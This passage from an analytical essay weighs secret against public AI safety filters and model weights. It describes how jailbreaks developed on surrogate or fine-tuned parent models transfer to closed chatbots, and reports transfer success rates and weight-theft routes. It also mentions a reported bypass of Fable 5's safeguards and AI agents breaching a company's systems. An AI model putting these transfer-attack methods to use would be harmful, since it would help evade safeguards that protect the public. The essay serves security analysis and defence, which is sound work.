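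Because gpt-oss-safeguard and Astra's filter share an approach, they are more likely to make similar mistakes, though their similar scores don't prove that they do. Their resemblance therefore fits poorly with the advice to keep working filters separate from public models.

In *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025), David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila in Canada, objected that the release would help attackers as well as defenders by making it easier to bypass "the classifiers and other similar safeguards". If he is right about similar safeguards, the release could harm even companies that never downloaded the filter, because an attack developed against a public filter may also work on a private one.

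Two others thought the risk was worth taking. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute in London expected "some kind of short-term pain" followed by defences much harder to get round. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, argued that determined attackers succeed anyway. On this view, the public filters are there to stop everyone else. Trager's group had accidentally found a method that beat the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time.

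Trager's argument is convincing for a small company that would otherwise have no filter. A leaky filter still stops most casual misuse, and the company can write its own policy for it without collecting thousands of examples. The argument is weaker for a filter that guards a dangerous capability, because one determined attacker can post a jailbreak for casual attackers to copy. Mavroudis's prediction depends on whether companies replace their copies of an old filter when a better one comes out.

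Another argument for outside scrutiny has little to do with jailbreaks. A filter reflects somebody's opinion about what counts as harmful, and the people it affects may want to check it. Vinay Rao, the technical head of OpenAI's partner ROOST, said in OpenAI's announcement that organisations deserve to study and modify critical safety technology. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, worried that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, one company's view of safety would become entrenched. Publishing a free filter makes that more likely, although it also lets anyone who disagrees change the rules.

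In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* announced ready-made policies for use with gpt-oss-safeguard, so a company that adopts them unchanged has a filter whose weights and rules are both public. That may be fine for a discussion forum, where a bad post that slips through usually does limited harm and a moderator can delete it, but it would be reckless to guard a model that could help someone make a pathogen this way.

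### Two image filters with different secrets

Technology companies searching for images of child sexual abuse had already tried both hiding a filter and handing it out. Microsoft developed PhotoDNA in 2009 with Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College. It converts a picture into a short code called a hash, which changes very little if somebody resizes or compresses the picture. Online services compare the hashes of users' pictures with those of known illegal ones. Microsoft has let many organisations use PhotoDNA but has never published how it works, because someone who knew could alter a picture just enough to avoid a match.

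Apple announced a similar system in August 2021. Its hashing program, NeuralHash, would run on customers' iPhones and check photos being uploaded to Apple's online storage. An early version was already in the phones' software. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had extracted it and posted a working copy. Others soon produced pairs of completely different images with the same hash.

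Apple replied that the extracted NeuralHash was not the final version and that the company had planned for outsiders to inspect it. Nobody at Apple would look at an account until about 30 of its photos had matched, and a second, independent hash on Apple's servers would then check those matches. So the system did not depend on hiding NeuralHash, and extracting it was not enough to defeat the system. Apple still postponed the plan the next month and dropped it in 2022, after a much wider argument about searching people's phones.

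PhotoDNA stayed secret far longer, mainly because most people never had a copy. But copies got out through software that included it, and by 2021 outsiders were studying how it worked. A filter that guards a closed model is easier to keep secret than either, because the developer doesn't have to give it to customers or other companies.

### The four questions applied to filters

A filter's decisions leak more easily than its weights. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so a thief or a dishonest employee would have to copy them from there. Every query reveals a decision, and the developer can't prevent that without closing the service. It can only limit how much attackers learn, by restricting accounts and saying less in each refusal.

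An attacker who has the weights can develop a jailbreak without the developer seeing the attempts. In the example with 600,000 queries, the attacker might then need only one account instead of 6,000. That is a large gain, but the attacker still has to use the finished jailbreak on the developer's service.

Developers can replace a filter most quickly when it takes its rules from a written policy. OpenAI, for example, often starts a new model with strict rules for Safety Reasoner and relaxes them later. A filter like Anthropic's has to be retrained, and some old jailbreaks will probably still work afterwards. The developer can start either repair only once it knows something is wrong, and a thief who practises in private gives it little reason to suspect a problem.

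The remaining layers protect less than their number suggests. In Anthropic's test of the first version, the model's refusal training alone stopped only 14% of jailbreaks. If an attacker could reliably beat the filter, the developer would have to rely mostly on account checks and bans until it had trained a new filter. Jailbreaks do tend to make the model less capable. Two of the kind that got past the older filters cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. Cunningham and colleagues don't count on this, because the damage varied so much between the two that attackers could probably find a jailbreak that does less damage.

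## Attack transfer: when a secret model can be attacked through a similar public one

If a model or filter is secret, attackers can test it only through the developer's service, where each failed attempt puts an account at risk. They can avoid most of that risk by first developing a jailbreak on a surrogate, a model they control and use in place of the target. They send the jailbreak to the target only once it works on the surrogate. If it also works on the target, the attack has transferred.

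The value of secrecy therefore depends on how often attacks transfer. Suppose a developer bans accounts after 50 flagged requests, and an attacker has many jailbreaks that all work on a surrogate. If each has a 2% chance of working on the target, independently of the others, the attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding within 50 tries. If each has a 0.1% chance, that falls to about 5%. At 20%, the attacker needs five tries on average, and the developer may see only four refusals before the attack succeeds. These figures are rough because real jailbreaks often fail for the same reason, so their results aren't independent. But even a low transfer rate can undo much of the benefit of hiding the weights.

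### Why the same attack works on different models

The same input can get past two companies' models even though their weights differ. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that models trained on similar data for similar purposes learn to give similar outputs, even if they compute them differently, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

Changing the input can affect two models in the same way, while making the same change to their activations may not, because the models can represent the same information differently. Suppose two accountants add up the same invoices, one in pounds and the other in pence. If someone alters an invoice (the input), both get the same wrong total. If someone adds 5 to a figure in each accountant's workings (the activations), one total is wrong by £5 and the other by 5p.

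Gupta and colleagues make this precise with a simplified model whose output is

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of activations for the input x, and w is a list of weights. A second model can have the activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two models always give the same output because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so any change to x affects both outputs equally. But adding δ to the activations shifts the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the strongest attack on the first model's activations has on average about 1% as much effect on the second, and is as likely to push the output away from the attacker's goal as toward it.

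Real models behaved much as this predicts. The researchers trained ten image classifiers, programs that label pictures, which differed only in their random starting points. Pictures altered to fool one classifier fooled the others about as often, but activations altered to fool one rarely fooled the others.

By contrast, when the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model from Meta into 13 versions, attacks on the activations of one version often worked on the others. The versions' activations had an average similarity above 0.9, where 1 means they point in the same direction, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. A chatbot's users can't attack its activations directly because they can change only its input, but these figures show that a fine-tuned model still has much in common with its parent.

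### Hiding whether a model has a defence

An attacker who knows something about the target may be able to choose a better surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measures how much it helps an attacker to know whether the developer has defended the model. The paper studies image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Developers can defend a classifier by, for example, training it to resist altered pictures.

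The researchers ran nine attacks on 181 classifiers, using 18 of them as surrogates and the rest as targets. The pictures came from two standard collections, CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in 10 categories, and ImageNet, which has larger ones in 1,000. On average, attackers did better when the surrogate matched the target, with both defended or both undefended. The table gives the share of pictures that the targets mislabelled, averaged over the nine attacks. The researchers tried three defended surrogates for each collection, and the table uses whichever one makes the gap smallest.

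| Pictures and target | No attack | Mismatched surrogate | Matching surrogate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5.98% | 28.21% | 77.41% | 49.20 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.28% | 14.82% | 19.43% | 4.61 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.22% | 32.38% | 57.43% | 25.05 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.34% | 30.04% | 31.75% | 1.71 |

Matching the surrogate to the target mattered far more when the target was undefended. Individual results also varied around the averages. With one of the better attacks on CIFAR-10, switching to a defended surrogate raised the extra errors on defended targets from 3.4 to 17.2 points. Against defended ImageNet targets, the two weakest attacks did no better with a matching surrogate. The strength of the surrogate's own defence made little difference.

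If matching helps attackers, a developer may want to hide its choice. Fenaux and colleagues compare two games. In the first, the choice is hidden, so the developer and the attacker choose at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. In the second, the developer discloses its choice before the attacker picks a surrogate.

Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time when the attacker's surrogate matches the developer's choice of model and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If the developer discloses its choice, the attacker can match it and succeed 60% of the time. If the developer chooses between two models by coin toss and hides the result, any surrogate the attacker picks will match only half the time. The attack then succeeds ½ × 60% + ½ × 30% = 45% of the time, 15 percentage points less than with disclosure.

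Kerckhoffs would have accepted this kind of secrecy, because the developer can announce that it tossed a coin and the attacker still succeeds only 45% of the time, as long as the result stays hidden. The result works like a key with only two possible values, so an attacker who can try twice will use one surrogate of each kind. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 84% for two attempts with the matching surrogate after the result is disclosed. After ten attempts, both figures are above 99%.

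Real developers have much less to gain from hiding whether their model is defended, because a defended model is usually safer even when the attacker's own model has the same defence. With one attack on ImageNet, the attacker succeeded 58.16% of the time when neither model had a defence, 36.41% when both did, 30.01% when only the target did, and 34.84% when only the attacker's model did. A developer that has to disclose its choice will defend the model, and the attacker will succeed 36.41% of the time. A developer that can hide its choice does best by leaving the model undefended at random about 22% of the time, which lowers the attacker's success rate only slightly, to 36.07%.

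Hiding that a model has a defence leaves the developer a third of a percentage point better off. Fenaux and colleagues analysed 18 combinations of attack and image dataset, and disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of them, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 and left the developer 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet. They conclude that transparency can harm security. Their results support this, but are much stronger evidence for defending a model than for hiding that it has a defence.

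### From image classifiers to language models

The secret in this game is whether the model is defended, which is hardly a secret for the big chatbots because companies such as Anthropic openly say that they defend them. A closer equivalent would be hiding which of several differently built filters is in use. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that mixing defences might protect a model better, especially if attacks on one don't transfer to another, but they didn't test this.

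We also can't assume that the gain is the same size for text as for pictures. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) adapted three techniques from image research to language models and found them less effective than the best attacks designed for text. Two teams failed to make picture-based jailbreaks transfer between models that accept both pictures and text. Gupta and colleagues later tried text jailbreaks on such models, and success rates on new models ranged from 0 to 100%.

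The best evidence on which language models share weaknesses comes from *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025). The researchers tested 20 open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model received 10,329 jailbreak attempts and answered each one ten times. The researchers then compared all 380 pairings of a source model with a target.

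To measure how similar two models were, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Two lists that share 50 prompts contain 150 different prompts in total, so their overlap is 50/150, or one third. Pairs of models rarely scored above 0.5.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted whether it would work on the other. This relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so a developer can't assume that an unusual model is safe. These results measure how predictable transfer is, not how common it is. If only the three strongest of 100 jailbreaks worked on a target, the prediction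 would be perfect even though 97 failed.

Angell and colleagues also tested whether similarity causes attacks to transfer. In each of three pairs of models, they trained one to imitate the other's answers to harmless questions. Similarity rose in every pair, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more likely to work on the original. So hiding a model's weights doesn't stop outsiders from making a closer surrogate, because they can train one on the model's ordinary answers. The researchers think stronger refusal training can't fix this, and recommend separate filters outside the model. Their targets were open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the effect on a large commercial model could be smaller.

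### Attacks on commercial chatbots

Transfer became a prominent worry in July 2023, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* reported that attacks prepared on small open models, chiefly Vicuna, worked on commercial chatbots that the researchers had no special access to. The success rates were 87.9% for GPT-3.5, 66% for Google's PaLM-2, 53.6% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. (A table in the same paper gives 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4.) These figures are generous because they count a request as a success if any of several attempts worked.

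Vicuna's developers had trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT. The resulting similarity may explain why GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable and Claude 2 was not, although the experiment didn't isolate that cause.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the attacks on 13 open models and got inconsistent results. On three of them, the attacks had no effect on average. Attacks prepared on one size of Llama 2 didn't reliably work even on the other size. Models trained on comparisons of better and worse answers resisted well, while those trained only to copy good answers were easy to attack.

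Meade and colleagues also reproduced the result for GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They drew no strong conclusion from this because OpenAI might have patched its models or added filters without telling anyone. The possibility of such undisclosed changes makes it harder for outsiders to tell how well secrecy protects a model.

Success rates reported in 2026 vary widely. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports 82% success on GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then a very old model, but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. A preliminary test in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) found 21% success when moving attacks from open-weight to proprietary models. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), attacks prepared on a single open model drew harmful content from closed OpenAI and Google models 76.7% of the time, or 22.5% if only the most harmful answers count. Because a change of definition alone can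 make a threefold difference, it would be a mistake to average or rank these studies.

A November 2026 study makes comparison easier because it gave many models the same test. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, prepared attacks on one open model, Qwen2.5-14B, and tried them on 45 others. These are the results for seven of the families:

| Family | Weights | Models | Range of transfer rates | Average |
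|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | Closed | 3 | 17.5–24.2% | 20.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT | Closed | 3 | 29.5–36.3% | 32.9% |
| Meta's Llama | Open | 4 | 24.0–50.2% | 35.4% |
| Google's Gemma | Open | 5 | 32.4–43.9% | 38.2% |
| Google's Gemini | Closed | 3 | 36.2–47.5% | 41.0% |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Open | 10 | 35.5–60.6% | 47.6% |
| Vicuna | Open | 3 | 58.7–64.8% | 61.8% |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's model families had the lowest averages. The newest models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, were about a year old, so the figures don't cover either company's current models.

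### Secrecy, training or filters

Keeping weights secret can't directly explain the low rates for Claude and GPT, which are both closed, because the attacker in a transfer test never uses the target's weights, even if they are public. The results fit this. Google's closed Gemini models had slightly higher rates than its open Gemma models, and two open Llama models, at 24.0% and 26.1%, had lower rates than every GPT model. Small differences mean little, though. Wu and colleagues used 169 attacks per test, so a rate near 30% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Secrecy might still help indirectly, if a developer that shares neither its models nor its data ends up with a model less like the public ones.

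Better refusal training is a plausible explanation, and so are filters on the closed services. Wu and colleagues mention both, along with model size, and say their experiments can't distinguish between them.

Their data on open models does show that access to a target's weights can help an attacker very little. For 11 models with 6 to 9 billion parameters, they also prepared attacks using each target's own weights. Those attacks succeeded 53.6% of the time on average, compared with 51.7% for attacks prepared on the Qwen surrogate, so hiding the weights would have lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points. However, these models were weakly protected to begin with, and outsiders can't make the same comparison for Claude or GPT because they don't have the weights.

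Some of the apparent transfer may also come from weakness in the target itself. Wu and colleagues started with prompts that were already jailbreaks. On the same 11 models, the unprepared prompts worked 16% to 40% of the time, and preparing them on the surrogate added 18 to 28 percentage points. They did not report a success rate for the unprepared prompts on the closed models, so some of Claude's 20.8% may have nothing to do with the surrogate.

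A developer could separate these explanations by running one set of attacks on several versions of its own system. It would start with the unprepared prompts to see how many succeed without a surrogate. Then it would try the prepared attacks on the full service, and again with the filters switched off. If 20% got through the full service and 45% got through without filters, the filters would be stopping more than half of the attacks that beat the model. Repeating the test on a copy of the model from before its last round of safety training would show what that training added.

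A developer could measure the value of secrecy by giving one team the secret weights and another team only public models, then testing both teams' attacks on the full service. If the team with the weights succeeded 70% of the time and the other team 20%, secrecy would be preventing many attacks from succeeding. If the rates were 25% and 20%, theft of the weights would not make the service's refusals much easier to bypass, though the thief would also gain the model's capabilities.

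### Releasing a relative of a closed model

Many companies build a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which gives attackers an obvious surrogate. Tan and colleagues tested this risk by making five fine-tuned versions of each of eight open-weight chat models. The attacker could study the public parent but couldn't query the private versions while preparing the attack. Attacks transferred best when they were prepared on the target's own parent.

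Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret helped against one standard attack, which had an average success rate of 49.8% when the attacker had those weights and 21.9% when the attacker had only the parent model. But the researchers then developed a better attack that used the parent and other models fine-tuned from it. This attack succeeded 75.9% of the time on average without access to the target.

Further safety training of the private versions lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points, while compressing or watermarking them made little difference. The better attack often succeeded more than 60% of the time even when the surrogate came from an unrelated model family. A model with no public parent is therefore at lower risk but can still be attacked this way.

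It is less clear how much an attacker gains from a public model that only shares a developer with the secret one. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) used open models from the same companies as stand-ins for two closed models that accept pictures, and its chosen pairings beat random ones. But attacks didn't reliably transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2, which shared a developer. The Qwen surrogate also had no clear advantage against its own family. Preparing the attacks on it added 23 and 25 points for the two Qwen models in the group of 11, and an average of 23 for the other nine.

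Transfer also depends on the relative strength of the two models. *ContextualJailbreak* found that attacks developed on stronger open models often worked on smaller ones, but that the largest open model resisted most attacks developed on the others. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, similarly warns that access to advanced models puts weaker ones at greater risk. A developer that releases a small model and keeps a much stronger one private therefore gives attackers a fairly poor surrogate, though narrowing the gap would make it a better one. Defenders may also be able to use transfer from large models to small ones. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether small models can help catch jailbreaks aimed at large ones, and gives an example of a jailbreak for a 70-billion-parameter model that also worked on one more than 500 times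 smaller.

All these studies attacked models or image classifiers, so applying their results to a filter like the one on GPT-6 Astra involves some guesswork. If OpenAI trained that filter from the same weights as its public gpt-oss-safeguard, the results for parent models and their fine-tuned versions are the best guide, and they are worrying. If OpenAI built the two separately, the Llama 2 results may be a better guide. OpenAI describes the filters as "similar", which fits either case.

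OpenAI could check whether attacks transfer by testing the private filter on inputs that beat the public one. If the private filter misses a much larger share of these than of other jailbreaks, attackers can do much of their practice on the public filter without OpenAI seeing it. Any developer can run this test before publishing a filter similar to one it relies on, while it can still change the private filter or withhold the public one.

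## Secret weights: what they protect and how they can be lost

A jailbreak developed on a public model still has to work on the developer's service, where the developer may notice it. Someone who has the main model's weights doesn't need the service, and this is developers' best argument for keeping those weights secret. While the weights stay on their computers, developers can filter and log every request, close accounts, and update the safeguards for everyone at once.

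Anthropic needed this control in mid-2026. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that exposed the hacking abilities of the underlying Mythos model, and the US government temporarily imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic later redeployed Fable 5 with a safety margin built into its filter. If the company had published the weights, it could not have recalled them, and every downloaded copy would have kept working as before.

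Toby Shevlane, who co-wrote the analysis of GPT-2 and disclosure, named this arrangement "structured access" in 2022. The developer lets people use a model on terms it can change, without giving them a copy to alter or reproduce. Shevlane offered this as an alternative to publishing a model or keeping it from everyone, which were more or less OpenAI's choices with GPT-2. But customers must trust the developer with their data, researchers can study only what they can see through the service, and the arrangement works only while the weights stay secret.

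### How weights compare with a key

The former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, compares weights with private keys in cryptography. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites routinely succeed in protecting keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. They can do so partly because hardly anyone needs to read the keys. Similarly, a chatbot's users and most of its developer's staff need the model's answers but not its weights.

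Weights are also very large, which helps the defender. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes. That is 125 billion times the size of a 128-bit key, and too much for anyone to memorise or dictate. A thief could copy the model in under half an hour at 10 gigabits per second, but would need 23 days at one megabyte per second, giving the developer much longer to notice.

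Experts interviewed for *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND, argued heatedly about such speed limits. Some thought a limit would be very effective and barely affect legitimate use, while others thought it would be ineffective and do severe harm. A rough calculation suggests why they might disagree. Suppose a service runs on 1,000 groups of machines, each with a full copy of a two-terabyte model. Each group sends out two gigabytes of answers a day, and the developer limits it to that amount. A thief who controls one group needs 1,000 days to copy the model, but a thief who controls all of them can take a different piece from each and finish in a day.

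A stolen key stops working once its owner replaces it, but stolen weights remain just as capable after the developer trains a new model. RAND (2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief can run the stolen model without the owner's system, and RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

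Brundage also compares weights with nuclear weapons, which fits this danger better. Governments have spent billions of dollars keeping them both secure and ready for use, so strong protection is possible even for something its owner can't make harmless by changing a number. But unlike a warhead, weights can be stolen without anything going missing, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

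### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers identified 38 ways of getting at weights, ranging from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They then described five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
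| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
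| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when in production use, eight independent layers |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

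RAND's experts mostly agreed about the first two security levels and disagreed more as the levels rose. At the highest levels, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted that a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

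It is hard to tell which level the leading developers have reached. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, says only that most of them "might already be implementing" the measures in the lower levels. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that specifically target the company, which is closest to SL3. OpenAI encrypts and monitors GPT-6 Astra's weights, but a developer at almost any level would do both, so these measures don't show which level it has reached. RAND's levels are not a certification scheme, so outsiders mostly have to rely on what a company says about its own security.

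### Whether weights are worth guarding

Brundage and the security engineer Alec Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, both doubt parts of this programme, but for different reasons.

Brundage has doubts about strict security because it slows research, and a company that is only a few months ahead of its rivals has little time to lose. In early 2025 he expected companies to improve their security gradually, but not fast enough to stop the most sophisticated states from stealing the extremely powerful models the companies would soon build. He therefore wants governments to share the cost of better tools and companies to reserve the strictest protection for the weights of their most sensitive models. He thinks protecting most research ideas would be too burdensome, because an employee can leave with one in their head.

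Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that ideas are harder to protect than weights, because ideas are spread across code, documents and conversations, but don't think the problem is hopeless. Leaked ideas make secret weights less valuable, since a competitor who knows how to train a model doesn't have to steal it. Training a model to a given level of performance also quickly gets cheaper. The study reports that the computation needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a training run that needed $200 million of computation would need about $9 million three years later, even if chips got no cheaper.

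Muffett thinks guarding weights is pointless, and compares it with AT&T's attempt to control the source code of the Unix operating system. Universities needed the code for research, so AT&T gave it to them under strict legal conditions, which people largely ignored. In the mid-1990s the open-source system Linux became a credible replacement, and most commercial versions of Unix eventually died out. Muffett thinks AI is going the same way much faster, and points out that hobbyists already run a 671-billion-parameter model on $1,500 computers. He doesn't object to RAND's advice as ordinary corporate security, but he thinks companies compete best by giving their work away and staying ahead.

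His analogy is strongest on substitutes, since a closed model's weights are hardly worth stealing if an open model can do the same things. But Muffett is mainly concerned with who will lead the industry, and a developer that loses the lead might still have kept a dangerous model away from criminals for a year. AT&T also had to hand out copies of its code, whereas the developer of a closed model doesn't have to hand out its weights. Linux took about twenty years to arrive, far longer than anyone guarding a dangerous model is asking for.

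### Known losses

The first famous leak was of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023 and shared with approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on an online forum. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. RAND counts at least one of these leaks, and perhaps both, as the permanent loss of a model that was then among the best in the world.

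Both models leaked after their developers had given copies to outsiders, so the cases resemble the French army's code dictionary more than a break-in. They are good evidence that weights don't stay secret for long when many people have copies, but much weaker evidence about weights that never leave the developer's computers. No theft of a leading closed model's weights seems to have become public since.

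On 9 October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, as TechSpot reported that month. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the engineer pleaded not guilty.

In the other case, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, through another company's software, and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet (October 2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

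As far as anyone has disclosed, neither incident tested the defences around the weights. A microphone in a meeting room could pick up research plans but not two terabytes of weights. Cathedral's agents showed that an attacker could get quite far into a leading AI company's other systems in half a day. The weights were apparently elsewhere, which is reassuring, but in both cases that claim comes from the company that had the incident.

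### Why these cases don't give a leak rate

Dividing the number of known thefts by the number of years would understate the leak rate, because the public knows about only some of the thefts. RAND says the most capable attackers often remain inside a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. A company that discovers a theft may also keep quiet about it.

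Even a complete record of thefts would be too short to rule out a yearly risk of nearly one in ten per developer. Suppose ten developers had each guarded a leading model for three years, and we knew for certain that nobody had stolen any of them. If the true risk were 5% per developer per year, there would still be about a 21% chance of seeing no thefts. If it were 9.5%, the chance would be 5%.

The risk has probably also changed since 2023, because models have become more valuable to steal and developers have spent more on guarding them. Two leaks and two near misses are too few to tell which change has been larger.

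### Copying a model without its weights

A competitor can obtain some of a model's abilities without its weights by distillation, which means training a weaker model on the stronger model's answers to many questions. The competitor can collect those answers through the developer's own service.

Developers distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique widely used and legitimate. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude in breach of its terms. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

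ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) describes a larger accusation, made in June. In a letter to US senators, Anthropic attributed about 28.8 million exchanges and 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer might easily reach. A developer that checks each account separately could therefore miss such a campaign, so it has to look for patterns across accounts.

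The dispute became political in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused the company of copying Fable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) notes that the administration was also backing open-weight models at the time. Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and objected only to covert copying on an industrial scale.

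Moonshot employee Randy Xia answered that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that copying, training and releasing a leading model in 15 days must be a Guinness world record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Fable 5 had first launched on 9 June, but five weeks is still a short time. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the startup Snorkel AI, thought it would be almost impossible to train a model as strong as K3 on Fable 5 so quickly, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Other researchers, quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to the lack of evidence.

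In September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* The agencies accuse six companies of making distillation the core of how they develop AI, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They also state that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3.

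The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1's release in early 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These oddities don't disprove the main accusation, but they make it harder to rely on the details.

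China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and accuses the United States of double standards. Some people outside China were also unsympathetic to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) mentioned, alongside its complaint, the $1.5 billion the company had agreed to pay authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models.

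Anthropic's account figures are specific enough to make large-scale copying plausible, but nobody has shown how much it contributed to any particular model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much the wider Chinese industry depends on copying. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total about 29 billion tokens, well under 1% of what developers use to train a large model from scratch. That could teach a capable model new skills, but it couldn't replace the rest of its training. Brundage made a similar point about R1, which was weaker than OpenAI's best models even if DeepSeek had partly distilled it from one of them.

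Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's protections. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but it is right that the copier doesn't get the filters or the account checks. The copy may learn to refuse some requests if its training answers include refusals, though the copier can easily leave those out. Filters on the original model help here, because the copy can't learn a dangerous skill from answers that Claude never gives.

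The agencies also advise developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. This would be another hidden safeguard, like the one Anthropic first built into Fable 5 and then made visible. It might work against copiers, who would find it hard to tell which answers were bad. But if a developer suspected the wrong customer, that customer would get worse answers and have no way of finding out.

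### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Kimi K3 also affects how long secret weights are worth protecting. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, and developers in blind tests by the evaluation company Arena preferred it to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told Fortune (2026) that open-source Chinese models were surpassing closed American ones. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

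K3 came out about five weeks after Fable 5's launch, and about three months after Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview in April. This suggests a gap of roughly one to three months that summer. But people's preferences for one model's web pages don't measure whether it is as good at breaking into networks or designing a pathogen. Developers also hold unreleased models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have launched stronger ones since July. A gap of several months seems a reasonable assumption for general ability at the end of 2026, but it could be much longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill.

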